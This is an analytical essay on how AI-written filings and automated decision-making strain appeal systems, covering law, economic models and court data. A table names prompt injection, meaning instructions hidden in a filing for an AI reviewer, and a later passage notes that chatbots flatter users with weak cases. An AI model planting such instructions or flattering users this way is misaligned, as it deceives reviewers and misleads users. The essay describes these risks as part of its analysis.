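# Appeals Against Automated Decisions When AI Can Game or Overwhelm Them

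## What is an appeal supposed to do, and how can AI undermine it?

An appeal asks someone to review a decision and change it if it was wrong. People appeal when an agency refuses them a benefit, an insurer will not pay for treatment, or a social media platform takes down a post. Software has made some of these decisions for decades, and AI now makes or shapes a growing share of them. Large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind current chatbots, can also write appeals, read them, and propose rulings. Appeals exist to catch mistakes, and it is unclear how well they still do so when AI is used at each of these stages.

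A Michigan case that did not involve AI shows the parts of the process. *Contestability*, by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, describes how the state refused welfare assistance to Walter Barry because a database wrongly listed outstanding felony warrants against him. Federal and state law bar "fleeing felons" from assistance. Barry and others sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held that Michigan had denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

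Michigan's refusal was the first decision, meaning the one being challenged, whether a machine, a person or both made it. The next step is notice. Barry needed to know that the state had linked him to a warrant, and which one; a letter saying only that he did not qualify would have given him nothing to answer. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which presents recommendations from a 2024 workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, treats understandable notice as a precondition of any challenge and lists opaque letters and claims of trade secrecy among the obstacles.

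Then the person affected, the appellant, has to file the appeal in time and in a form that the agency accepts, and a reviewer has to decide it. A lot depends on which question the reviewer asks. The legal question was whether Barry was a fleeing felon, but the software could establish only whether a database listed a warrant against him. A reviewer who only consults the database again will find the same warrant and confirm the same mistake. The recommendations in Lawfare address this problem in general terms: if the legal test for a benefit is "medical necessity", the factors that a program weighs must not become the only way to prove it.

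If the appeal succeeds, a remedy follows, which in Barry's case is the benefit itself. The last stage, and the easiest to forget, is correcting whatever produced the error. Unless somebody repairs the record, the next automated check will flag Barry again. The same thing will happen to people who never appeal if the state keeps treating a database match as proof. A dispute in Arkansas reached this stage through a lawsuit, with a ruling that reached far beyond the people who sued. In 2017, as Bellovin notes, the state's Supreme Court found that the human services department had adopted a new method for assessing home health care without proper notice.

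The whole route, inside and outside the organisation that made the first decision, is the appeal channel.

### What appeals are for

An appeal's most obvious purpose is to fix one error. The most important error here is the wrongful refusal, a first decision against someone that a careful and fully informed review would reverse.

A second purpose of appeals is to help the decision-maker find recurring errors. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in the full report of the same workshop, describe challenges as a valuable way to discover systemic errors and improve the system. This matters more for software than for human officials, because a faulty program makes the same mistake every time its conditions recur, while a tired official's mistakes are scattered. One well-documented reversal can therefore expose thousands of bad decisions, but only if someone looks for the pattern. If the agency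 pays the successful appellant and closes the file without fixing the program, the same error will continue to affect other people.

The third job is to give the person a hearing. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on procedural justice research, which finds that people accept even adverse decisions more readily when the authority gives reasons they can follow. Abiri argues that an accurate system can still lack legitimacy, because people also ask what gives it the right to rule on them and whether they can answer back. Abiri proposes a second look, which requires accessible challenges, impartial review and remedies that fix "both outcomes and rules". Abiri also cautions that a platform can build a court-like appeals body and make its moderation less arbitrary without ever explaining why a private company should hold that much power over speech.

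An appeal can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. An AI reviewer might correct individual errors faster and more consistently than an overworked tribunal, but leave appellants feeling that nobody had listened. A patient official might listen for an hour and then uphold a wrongful refusal because the file was wrong. Anyone evaluating an appeal channel therefore has to specify which job they are assessing.

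People arguing about appeals constantly cite the appeal rate, which is the share of adverse first decisions that people appeal, and the overturn rate, which is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer reverses the first decision. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. People appeal 4 per cent of the refusals, or 400, and the reviewer overturns half of those. If every reversal is right, appeals have corrected 200 of the wrongful refusals and left 800 in place. The overturn rate of 50 per cent is a poor guide to the agency's error rate among refusals, which is 10 per cent, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases than the rest, or just more time and better advice.

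### The legal rights

American law on the subject starts with *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision. New York City had cut off John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. The Court held that a person must have a chance to be heard, and that the hearing must suit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". In Bellovin's summary, most welfare recipients could neither prepare a suitable written case nor afford a professional to do it, so they had to be able to argue in person. They also had to see the evidence against them so that they could show it to be untrue. The reasoning about evidence applies directly to Barry's phantom warrants. The argument for appearing in person depends on poor people being unable to produce good written arguments, and LLMs have begun to make that less true.

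Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a full hearing before the government stopped a man's disability benefits. It told courts to weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrongful result under the existing procedure, along with the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards. AI affects the second and third factors. A claimant can argue that an error-prone model makes a full hearing more valuable, while an agency facing a surge of AI-written appeals can argue that hearings have become too expensive. The agency's argument is weaker if AI also makes review cheaper.

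Due process binds only governments. European law reaches private companies too, through several separate instruments.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law permits such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the organisation must at least offer human intervention, a chance for the person to give their view, and a way to contest the outcome. Because the restriction covers only "solely" automated decisions, an organisation that puts an official at the end of the process can argue that Article 22 no longer applies, even if the official nearly always accepts the machine's output. It is disputed whether such an official adds any protection in practice.

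The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, sets more specific rules. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge, and forbids the platform to decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but does not have to follow its ruling.

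The newest right is in Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems, where the decision significantly affects a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk areas. Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the right still applies when an official is involved at the end of the process. It entitles the person to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a second decision.

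It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the rules that classify and govern this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. Read literally, the right to an explanation already applies, but to a category of systems whose defining rules do not. A claimant can argue that Article 86 points directly to the list of uses in the Act's annex, without relying on the postponed rules. The organisation can reply that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The position is even less clear for older systems, because the Act leaves out high-risk systems already on the market before those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, and gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to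 bring theirs into line. If an existing benefits system turns someone down in 2026, they can argue that Article 86 entitles them to an explanation, but the outcome is uncertain.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside the audits and impact assessments that most American proposals preferred. They point out that the data protection regulation clearly establishes a right to contest, but that regulators had given no meaningful guidance on what it involves. Article 22 does not specify how quickly the organisation must respond, what evidence the person may see, how independent the reviewer must be, or whether a successful challenge obliges anyone to fix the system. Kaminski and Urban looked for answers in schemes that already handle private disputes in bulk, including American rules on copyright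 takedowns and disputed credit card charges. The Digital Services Act has since set some of these rules for platforms. For most other automated decisions, the organisation that made the decision still has wide freedom to design the appeal against it.

### How each side can break the channel

Both that freedom and the appellants' new tools cause trouble. Gaming means winning, or avoiding reversal, by exploiting the review process rather than on the merits of the case. Either side can do it. Flooding is an AI-enabled rise in the number or length of submissions that strains the body receiving them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which coined the term "agentic flooding", separates a quantitative form (more requests) from a qualitative one (more complex requests). This distinction matters in practice because a cap on filings per person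 does not prevent anyone from submitting a ninety-page filing.

| Who acts | What they do | How AI can help them | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appellants | Flood the channel | LLMs draft more and longer filings at little cost | Backlogs and missed deadlines |
| Appellants | Deceive the reviewer | AI fabricates evidence, or the filing hides instructions to an AI reviewer (prompt injection) | Perhaps a higher overturn rate |
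| Decision-makers | Discourage appeals | Automated letters give vague reasons; chatbots add steps | Fewer appeals, which can pass for satisfaction |
| Decision-makers | Starve the reviewer of evidence | The system keeps no usable record of its reasons | Fewer reversals, which can pass for accuracy |
| Decision-makers | Ignore the result | The unchanged system repeats the error on the next person | Nothing, in the appeal figures |

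Schmitz and colleagues use a definition of flooding that depends on whether AI caused the surge and whether the surge strains the service, regardless of motive. It covers both a hostile group trying to incapacitate an agency and a thousand people with sound claims who could never before manage the forms. For those thousand people, the surge is a gain in access, and the strain shows how many people the old forms had kept out. Other cases fall between these two and are hard to label. LLMs sometimes invent facts or legal authorities, so an honest appellant may unknowingly file a long, confident and wrong appeal. Claims companies submit templated claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds, and some of those claims are good. Courts have long dealt with vexatious litigants, who file meritless cases in large numbers. They have the right to make each filing, and the harm comes from the total number.

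Volume is a poor test of abuse. The Digital Services Act uses a better one, which is whether a user frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints. After warning such users, platforms must suspend the handling of their complaints for a reasonable period. But someone has to read the complaints to apply this test, and an overloaded appeals channel is short of the capacity to do that.

Overload is easy to notice because queues lengthen, staff protest and ministers ask for money. The problems on the decision-makers' side of the table produce no such signs, and some require no bad intent. Every appeal has friction, meaning the time, money, knowledge and effort it requires of the appellant, and an organisation can add to it as easily by neglect as by design. Schmitz and colleagues cite research finding that some governments tolerate, or even deliberately maintain, burdens that keep people from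 taking up services.

The invented agency from earlier shows how good this kind of failure can look. It again refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, but its letters are now vaguer and its system no longer gives the reviewer a usable record. Appeals fall from 400 to 100, and the overturn rate drops from 50 to 20 per cent. The reviewer now reverses 20 refusals, down from 200, and at least 980 people who should have had the benefit go without it. Yet the lower figures make the agency appear to have fewer unhappy claimants and to make better decisions.

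## What changes when writing an appeal costs almost nothing?

Many people who could appeal decide that it is not worth the trouble, and often they are right. In a survey covered by TechTarget, 29 per cent of the people who had not challenged an unexpected medical bill said that the sum was too small to bother with. Economists model this decision by saying that a person appeals when pB > c, where p is the chance of winning, B is the value of winning and c is the cost of appealing. If the benefit is worth $500 and the chance of winning is 60 per cent, the appeal is worth $300 on average. Someone who would lose $100 in time and postage will file it, but someone who would lose $400 in unpaid leave, childcare and translation will not. Schmitz and colleagues note that individuals rarely behave so precisely, but that the model often describes a whole population well.

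LLMs mostly change c, the cost of appealing. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, asked an AI agent whether a house was in a fair council tax band, the valuation that sets a British household's local tax. The agent replied that the band was higher than all the neighbours'. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Loosemore estimates that the agent could have gathered the evidence, written the appeal and submitted it for about 12p. Loosemore stopped it before it filed anything, and the appeal might have failed, but at that price an appeal is worth filing even if it is very unlikely to succeed.

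*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who can hire a lawyer, represent themselves or drop the matter. Representing yourself makes sense only if the claim is worth more than the drafting cost divided by the chance of winning. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, the claim must be worth at least $667 if drafting costs $400, but only a little over $3 if drafting costs $2. The extra filings come partly from people who would otherwise have dropped the matter and partly from people who would have paid a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, hold the chance of winning fixed, although an LLM might raise it with a better argument or lower it with an invented precedent. They also expect a weaker effect in short-form proceedings, which never required much drafting.

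### Why a cost can be useful

Legal systems mostly wait for the losing side to appeal, rather than having higher courts pick which decisions to re-examine. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains this by noting that people who lose a case often have some idea whether the court made a mistake, and the right to appeal lets society use that knowledge. Because the higher court hears only a fraction of cases, correcting errors this way takes few resources, perhaps fewer than a general effort to make every first decision more accurate.

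This works only if people with bad cases mostly stay away. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) gives the exact condition, which is Rc > c > Rn. Here c is the cost of appealing, Rc is the return a person expects from an appeal when the first decision was wrong, and Rn is the expected return when it was right. Under this condition, people appeal if and only if the first decision was wrong. A fee can restore the condition if the cost is too low, and a subsidy can if it is too high. In the $500 example, a person with a 60 per cent chance of winning expects $300. If nobody whom the agency rightly refused has more than a 30 per cent chance, none of them expects more than $150. Any cost between $150 and $300, the same for everyone, would separate the two groups perfectly. But someone who has just lost a benefit may not have $200 to spend on an appeal.

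Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* objected to the assumption that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. If only people with good cases appeal, the filing itself is evidence. Shavell replied in 1996 that the teachers of civil procedure he had asked thought it unseemly, and perhaps reversible error, for a judge to give that as a reason. Cheap filing strengthens Shavell's side, because a reviewer who had learned to read persistence as a sign of merit would make serious mistakes once persistence cost 12p.

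Even before LLMs, there was reason to expect too many appeals. Shavell (2009) points out in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that appellants do not pay the other side's costs or the court's. At that time, about three quarters of American appeals failed. In Shavell's illustration, a full appeal costs society $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, so going straight to a full appeal is worthwhile for society only when the chance of reversal is above 40 per cent. An appellant who bears a small part of the $100,000 will appeal with much worse odds. An LLM lowers the appellant's cost further without lowering the reviewer's.

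Another argument for burdens concerns B. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) ask how a government can direct benefits to people who need them when it cannot observe need. One answer is an "ordeal", a pure burden that people must bear to qualify. If one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10, a procedure that takes 11 units from each will deter the second and still leave the first 89 units better off. They suggest that tedious paperwork may serve this purpose. For an ordeal to work, it must be substantially more burdensome for impostors than for the intended recipients. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that any workable set of restrictions will let some impostors through and deny some people who should qualify.

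### Who the cost keeps out

Paperwork often doesn't meet that condition. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of burden: learning that a service exists and what it requires, complying with those requirements, and the psychological strain of dealing with the state. People with the fewest resources and the greatest needs may struggle most with all three. A form that takes a confident native speaker an hour can take someone with poor English a week, and some may never finish it.

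Some people never consider whether an appeal is worth the effort. In the survey that TechTarget covered, 54 per cent of those who had not challenged a bill did not know that they could. According to the American Hospital Association's *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials* (2026), only about half of the patients whose insurer had refused cover appealed. The reasons for not appealing included uncertainty about whether they had the right, whether it would matter and whom to contact. Sunstein (2019), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, adds that inertia and the habit of putting off effort that brings only later gains make a burden more harmful than the hours it takes would suggest.

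The best test of the screening theory here comes from closures of the US Social Security offices that help people apply for disability benefits. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared areas that lost an office with areas that would lose one several years later. The closures reduced applications by 10 per cent and the number of people receiving benefits by 16 per cent. Both would have fallen by the same percentage if the closures had put off applicants at random, and the number of recipients would have fallen less than applications if they had put off mainly weak cases. The people who gave up were therefore more likely than the average applicant to qualify.

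They were also poorer and less educated. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, applications fell by 14 per cent among people who had not finished high school and 5 per cent among college graduates. Applications hardly fell among people with the mildest or the gravest disabilities, but they fell by 34 per cent among those in the "medium" group, whom the current rules treat as eligible. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved if those people count as deserving, but were a net gain if only severe disability deserves support. Whether a burden is justified therefore depends partly on who ought to get the benefit, which data on closures cannot settle.

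In an online appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the model behind the screening theory can also produce the opposite result. If the burden is time, people who could earn well elsewhere drop out first because they have more to lose. If the burden is mental effort, such as filling in complicated forms, the people least able to work may drop out first. An LLM is best at reducing mental effort. On this account, it removes the part of the burden that sorted people badly, but the weak cases which that part kept out will now come in too.

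### The arithmetic

The invented agency from the previous section can show both effects. It again refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, but now does so every month, with $500 at stake in each. The wronged people would win an appeal 60 per cent of the time. Half of them face a cost of $100 and half a cost of $400. The other 9,000 people, whom the agency rightly refused, all face a cost of $100, and their chances of winning range evenly from zero to 30 per cent. (When one of them wins, the reviewer has made a mistake.)

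At these costs, the 500 wronged people for whom an appeal costs $100 file one, and the 500 for whom it costs $400 do not. People who were not wronged need better than a 20 per cent chance of winning to make $100 worth spending, and a third of them, 3,000 people, have it. The agency receives 3,500 appeals, of which 500, or 14 per cent, are deserved. If the cost falls to $2 for everyone, all 1,000 wronged people appeal, and so do the roughly 8,880 others who have more than a 0.4 per cent chance of winning.

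| Each month | Old costs | $2 cost, all appeals decided | $2 cost, 4,000 decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals filed | 3,500 | 9,880 | 9,880 |
| Deserved appeals filed | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deserved share | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful refusals reversed | 300 | 600 | about 240 |
| Correct refusals reversed by mistake | 750 | about 1,350 | about 550 |
| Added to the backlog | 0 | 0 | 5,880 |

If the agency can decide every appeal, making appeals easy to write clearly improves access. Deserved appeals double, and so do the wrongful refusals that reviewers correct. But the agency's work nearly triples, and 600 more people a month get money they were not entitled to.

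If reviewers can handle only 4,000 appeals a month, the gain disappears. Reviewers who take cases as they come will reach about 405 deserved appeals a month, down from 500 when half of the wronged people could not afford to appeal, because so many weaker appeals are now in the pile. They will therefore correct fewer wrongful refusals than before. Cheaper appeals can help or hurt the people the agency wronged, depending on how many appeals reviewers can handle.

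Giving users better information about their chances would not reduce the number of appeals much. Suppose an LLM accurately estimates that a user has a 1 per cent chance of winning $500. The expected gain is $5 and the appeal costs $2, so the user should still file.

The least realistic assumption is that costs fall for everyone. People who do not know they can appeal will not ask a chatbot for help. Suppose everyone who faced a $100 cost now uses an LLM, but only half of the wronged people who faced a $400 cost do. Deserved appeals then rise to 750 instead of 1,000, and their share of the 9,630 total falls below 8 per cent. The agency handles almost as many appeals as it would if costs fell for everyone, but access improves by only half as much.

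### What a queue does

A backlog that grows by 5,880 appeals a month reaches about 70,600 after a year. At 4,000 decisions a month, someone who appeals then will wait about a year and a half for an answer.

A wait that long can amount to a refusal, because the person needs the money or the treatment now. In focus groups for the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, some patients who had appealed an insurer's decision said that while they waited, their provider had threatened to send the unpaid bills to debt collectors. One man whose insurer had refused a claim for a test paid the bill rather than pursue the claim, because he was afraid the bill might hurt his credit. Even winning an appeal does not always undo the harm of waiting. Deshpande and Li cite an estimate that an extra 2.4 months of processing time for a disability claim lowers applicants'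 later employment by one percentage point, and assume the loss in earnings lasts ten years.

Ordinarily a long queue limits itself by putting people off, but this one will not shrink much when filing costs $2. If the wait halves the value of the $500 to everyone, an appeal is still worth filing for anyone with more than a 0.8 per cent chance of winning, and the agency still receives about 9,760 appeals a month. The crowding falls on people who deal with the agency themselves, whereas those with an AI agent can leave it to wait on hold. After the Social Security closures, congestion at the remaining offices accounted for 54 per cent of the drop in applications, and longer journeys for only 4 per cent. It is quite possible, then, that appellants who use AI will crowd out those who do not, who may well be the people the old friction already hurt most.

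Many appeal channels have a second or third level, so people who lose can often appeal again. *The Price of Submission* (2026), a paper on academic publishing, supposes that each rejected manuscript goes on to another journal with probability r, up to a limit of J journals. One manuscript then produces 1 + r + r² + … attempts on average, with J terms in the sum. By the same formula, each case in a three-level appeal channel produces an average of 1.75 appeals if half of the losers continue each time, and 2.71 if nine in ten do. An agency that clears its own queue by rejecting appeals quickly may just be moving the work to the tribunal above it. Quick decisions also shorten the wait, which makes another attempt more attractive.

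Longer appeals do similar damage even if their number doesn't rise. If the agency still receives the original 3,500 appeals a month, has 4,000 staff hours to decide them, and spends an hour on each, it has 500 hours to spare. If LLM-written letters and attachments push the average to an hour and a half, the same staff can decide only 2,667 cases a month, and the backlog grows by more than 800 cases each month. Schmitz and colleagues record that some letters to German social courts have exceeded 4,000 pages. People who wrote by hand had to leave things out because their time was limited, which also saved the reader time.

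### What good writing used to show

A letter that dealt closely with the facts of a case used to show at least that someone had spent time on it. The clearest measurements of what happens when this is no longer true come from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. They used an LLM to score the written proposals on nine criteria, giving the most weight to signs that the worker had read the advertisement and understood the task.

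Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, employers paid more for this kind of attention. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value high scores, because workers who spent longer on a proposal scored higher and, once hired, were more likely to do the job well. By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15, and high scores no longer predicted a successful job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher. Applications per job had risen from 29 to 63, and the average proposal had grown from 89 words to 111.

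Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The real market had not reached that point in 2024, because tailoring a proposal still made some difference.

The result should carry over to appeals only in part. Employers on Freelancer.com had little else to go on, because a worker's visible record, including ratings, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in estimated ability. A reviewer usually has a case file and can ask for a payslip or a scan. The reviewer is also judging whether a claim meets a rule, which eloquence doesn't prove. If reviewers stop giving credit for polish, people who write badly are better off.

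The parallel is closer where the file contains little evidence and the outcome depends on whether the reviewer believes the appellant. Specific, consistent detail used to make someone's account of how pain limits an ordinary day more credible, because it took effort to invent. An LLM can supply such detail for anyone, so an honest account no longer stands out. The reviewer then has to seek confirmation by writing to a doctor or calling the appellant in, and both take longer than reading a letter. On Freelancer.com, employers seriously considered only about 17 of the 63 proposals. Employers with too many proposals can leave most of them unread, but a tribunal that owes every appellant a decision has to consider every appeal.

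## Have AI-written filings already overloaded courts and agencies?

US federal courts cannot leave surplus cases unread either, and people without lawyers now bring them many more cases than they used to. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined about 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11 per cent of cases involved a litigant without a lawyer (a "pro se" litigant). The share was still 11.4 per cent in fiscal 2023, which ended ten months after ChatGPT's release, but rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025.

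Self-represented cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year before fiscal 2023 to about 41,500 in fiscal 2025, while the number of cases brought through lawyers hardly changed. Nearly all the growth came from people suing without a lawyer. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer roughly doubled, to about 39,200, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,900. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, which looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, found their share still climbing, to 22.3 per cent in the quarter that ended in September 2025.

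The growth came mostly in the kinds of case where easier drafting should help most. Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into two groups according to how often people had represented themselves before 2022. The self-represented share rose sharply in types where it was already fairly high, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely changed in those where it was low, such as patent and product liability. An LLM can help someone write a clear account of how an employer treated them, but a patent case also takes expert witnesses and months of procedure. The rise was also national. In all but six states, there were more self-represented filings in fiscal 2025 than in any year before 2023.

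### How much of this is due to AI?

Shah and Levy do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Everyone with an internet connection gained access to LLMs at about the same time, so the only available comparison is with earlier years, not with courts where people lacked LLMs. Shah and Levy say that the pattern is "difficult to rationalize without generative AI playing a role", which is a weaker claim than that AI caused all of it.

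A more direct test used Pangram, a commercial tool for detecting AI-written text, on 200 complaints (the documents that open lawsuits) chosen at random from each year between 2019 and 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1 per cent of those from 2023, 3.5 per cent from 2024, 10.5 per cent from 2025 and 18 per cent from early 2026.

The 18 per cent figure comes from 36 of 200 complaints, so chance alone could put the true share anywhere between about 13 and 24 per cent. The sample includes complaints that lawyers wrote, so the figure does not measure the share of self-represented litigants who use AI. The sample also comes from a public archive that lawyers, journalists and researchers fill as they download court documents, so it under-represents complaints by people without lawyers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the share across all complaints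 is higher than 18 per cent.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked older reasons why people go to court without a lawyer, including lack of money. American household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot pay a lawyer. But people sued by creditors are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. For debt to be the explanation, it would have to be leading people to bring cases themselves, which is possible but is a different argument.

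Georgetown Law has a stronger argument about timing, which is that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Cohen-Sasson's figures give this some support. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 13.1 per cent of cases in the last four quarters before ChatGPT's release, compared with 11.3 per cent over the whole period from fiscal 2008, so something other than ChatGPT had apparently begun to push the share up. Georgetown Law also reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a rise from 10 to 14 per cent between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis, although Shah and Levy describe those years as stable. If Georgetown Law is right, economic hardship alone once produced an increase more than half as large as the recent one.

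Its other explanation is that the federal government has stopped suing on people's behalf. By October 2025 the consumer finance regulator had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had lost most of its lawyers. This would produce more plaintiffs in the relevant kinds of case. It may well explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the rise to 14.5 per cent in the year to September 2024, which came before the current administration took office.

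Georgetown Law distrusts the detector too. The benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not cover legal documents, and some detectors wrongly flag the writing of people whose first language is not English. The results from before 2023 resolve most of this objection. Pangram flagged only one complaint in 800 from that period, when hardly anyone could have used an LLM to write one. It should have flagged more if it mistook stiff legal prose or non-native English for AI writing. It may still miss AI text that somebody has reworded, but that would make the 18 per cent figure too low.

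The combined evidence makes it hard to believe that AI played no part. The concentration in cases that depend on drafting suggests that AI played a large part, though nobody has yet shown how large.

### What happened to the extra cases

Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record what the parties file and what the court orders, in the 54 of 94 federal districts with full data. Self-represented cases that began in the second quarter of 2025, the most recent quarter they could measure in full, generated 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before AI. There were about 90 per cent more of these cases, and they averaged 38 per cent more entries each. The average increase in total entries since late 2022 was much smaller, at 64 per cent.

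An entry can be a one-line scheduling order or a long motion, so a 158 per cent rise in entries does not mean an equal rise in work. Entries also rose in cases where both sides had lawyers, from about 18 to 22.5 per case, perhaps because lawyers use LLMs too.

By the simplest measure, the courts have not slowed down: they finish about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they did between 2015 and 2019. One reason may be that such cases were a small part of the docket before they nearly doubled. Even with that increase, total civil filings in fiscal 2025 were only about 14 per cent above the earlier average. The courts might not cope if total filings doubled, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

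Results for self-represented cases that ended within 180 days changed little after LLMs arrived, even though the model in the previous section predicts that easier filing attracts weaker cases, which should make results worse. Judges dismissed about 63 per cent of these cases, up from 60 per cent. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent, clear losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and clear wins stayed below 1 per cent. These figures leave out slower cases, which may turn out differently.

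Georgetown Law argues that Shah and Levy should have given more weight to the settlements, and it objects to calling people a "burden" for using the one kind of help they can afford. The absolute numbers support both sides. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, so several hundred more people each quarter reached some kind of agreement. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, and judges had to handle each of those too.

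Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that look AI-written with those that do not, using 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers in civil rights cases and a mixed group of claims under other federal statutes. A program scored each text on three features: how much its sentences vary in length, how often it uses words typical of LLMs, and how varied its vocabulary is. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also score highly. Among complaints that people drafted freely, without a court's standard form, the share with high scores rose 13.9 percentage points above that earlier level.

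| Freely drafted complaints since ChatGPT's release | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered, among finished cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among clear judgments | 6.4% | 8.4% |

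The difference in wins means little, because the flagged group had only 47 clear judgments and the plaintiff won three of them. The difference in dismissals is more solid, and it is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes hardly changed. Flagged complaints were about a sixth of the finished cases in this comparison, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by just over one percentage point, which a study of averages could easily miss.

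Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations for why better-looking complaints do worse. An LLM may supply citations and a legal tone but not the specific facts that a judge looks for. People may be filing weaker cases because filing is easier. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a person with a weak case may come to think it is strong. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. If LLMs weaken the complaints in good cases, some people would have done better to write their own in plain words. If LLMs lead people to file weak cases they would not otherwise have filed, the burden falls mainly on courts and defendants, and on plaintiffs who pay to bring hopeless cases.

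The growth in filings appears to come mostly from new litigants, not from a few habitual ones using AI to file many suits. The figures on first-time filers suggest this, although they count any plaintiff whose name had not appeared earlier in the sample, so some may have sued before in other kinds of case. In a preliminary check of surnames, Shah and Levy also found that new litigants account for most of the growth, with existing litigants filing somewhat more often.

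Self-represented filings have grown among the poorest plaintiffs, but they have grown more among people who can afford the filing fee. Filing a federal case costs $405, and people who cannot afford it can ask the court to waive the fee. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 35.9 per cent after it. Combined with the study's average filing numbers, this implies that cases with a waiver grew by about 30 per cent and cases without one by about 70 per cent.

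### Lawsuits and appeals

Most of these cases are new lawsuits rather than appeals. In a new lawsuit, the plaintiff tells a court what happened and asks for a remedy. Someone who challenges a denial of disability benefits in federal court must instead find a legal error in a decision an agency has already made on a written record.

In Shah and Levy's data, the surge in self-representation has little to do with challenges to another body's decision. Among the case types where self-representation later rose sharply, 94 per cent of cases before 2023 were original complaints. Among those where it barely changed, 30 per cent were petitions or requests to review another body's decision, including refusals of Social Security disability benefits. In Cohen-Sasson's breakdown, the self-represented share fell after ChatGPT's release by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and 3.7 points in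 immigration cases.

There is no sign yet of a surge in people without lawyers challenging benefit refusals in federal court. But a disability claimant normally reaches federal court only after several levels of appeal inside the Social Security Administration, and by then the dispute is about legal errors in a long file. The first appeal, in which people can explain in their own words why the decision is wrong, is more like the lawsuits that did surge. It is also cheaper and less formal than a lawsuit. For similar reasons, Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state and local courts, where rules are simpler and fees are typically about half as high.

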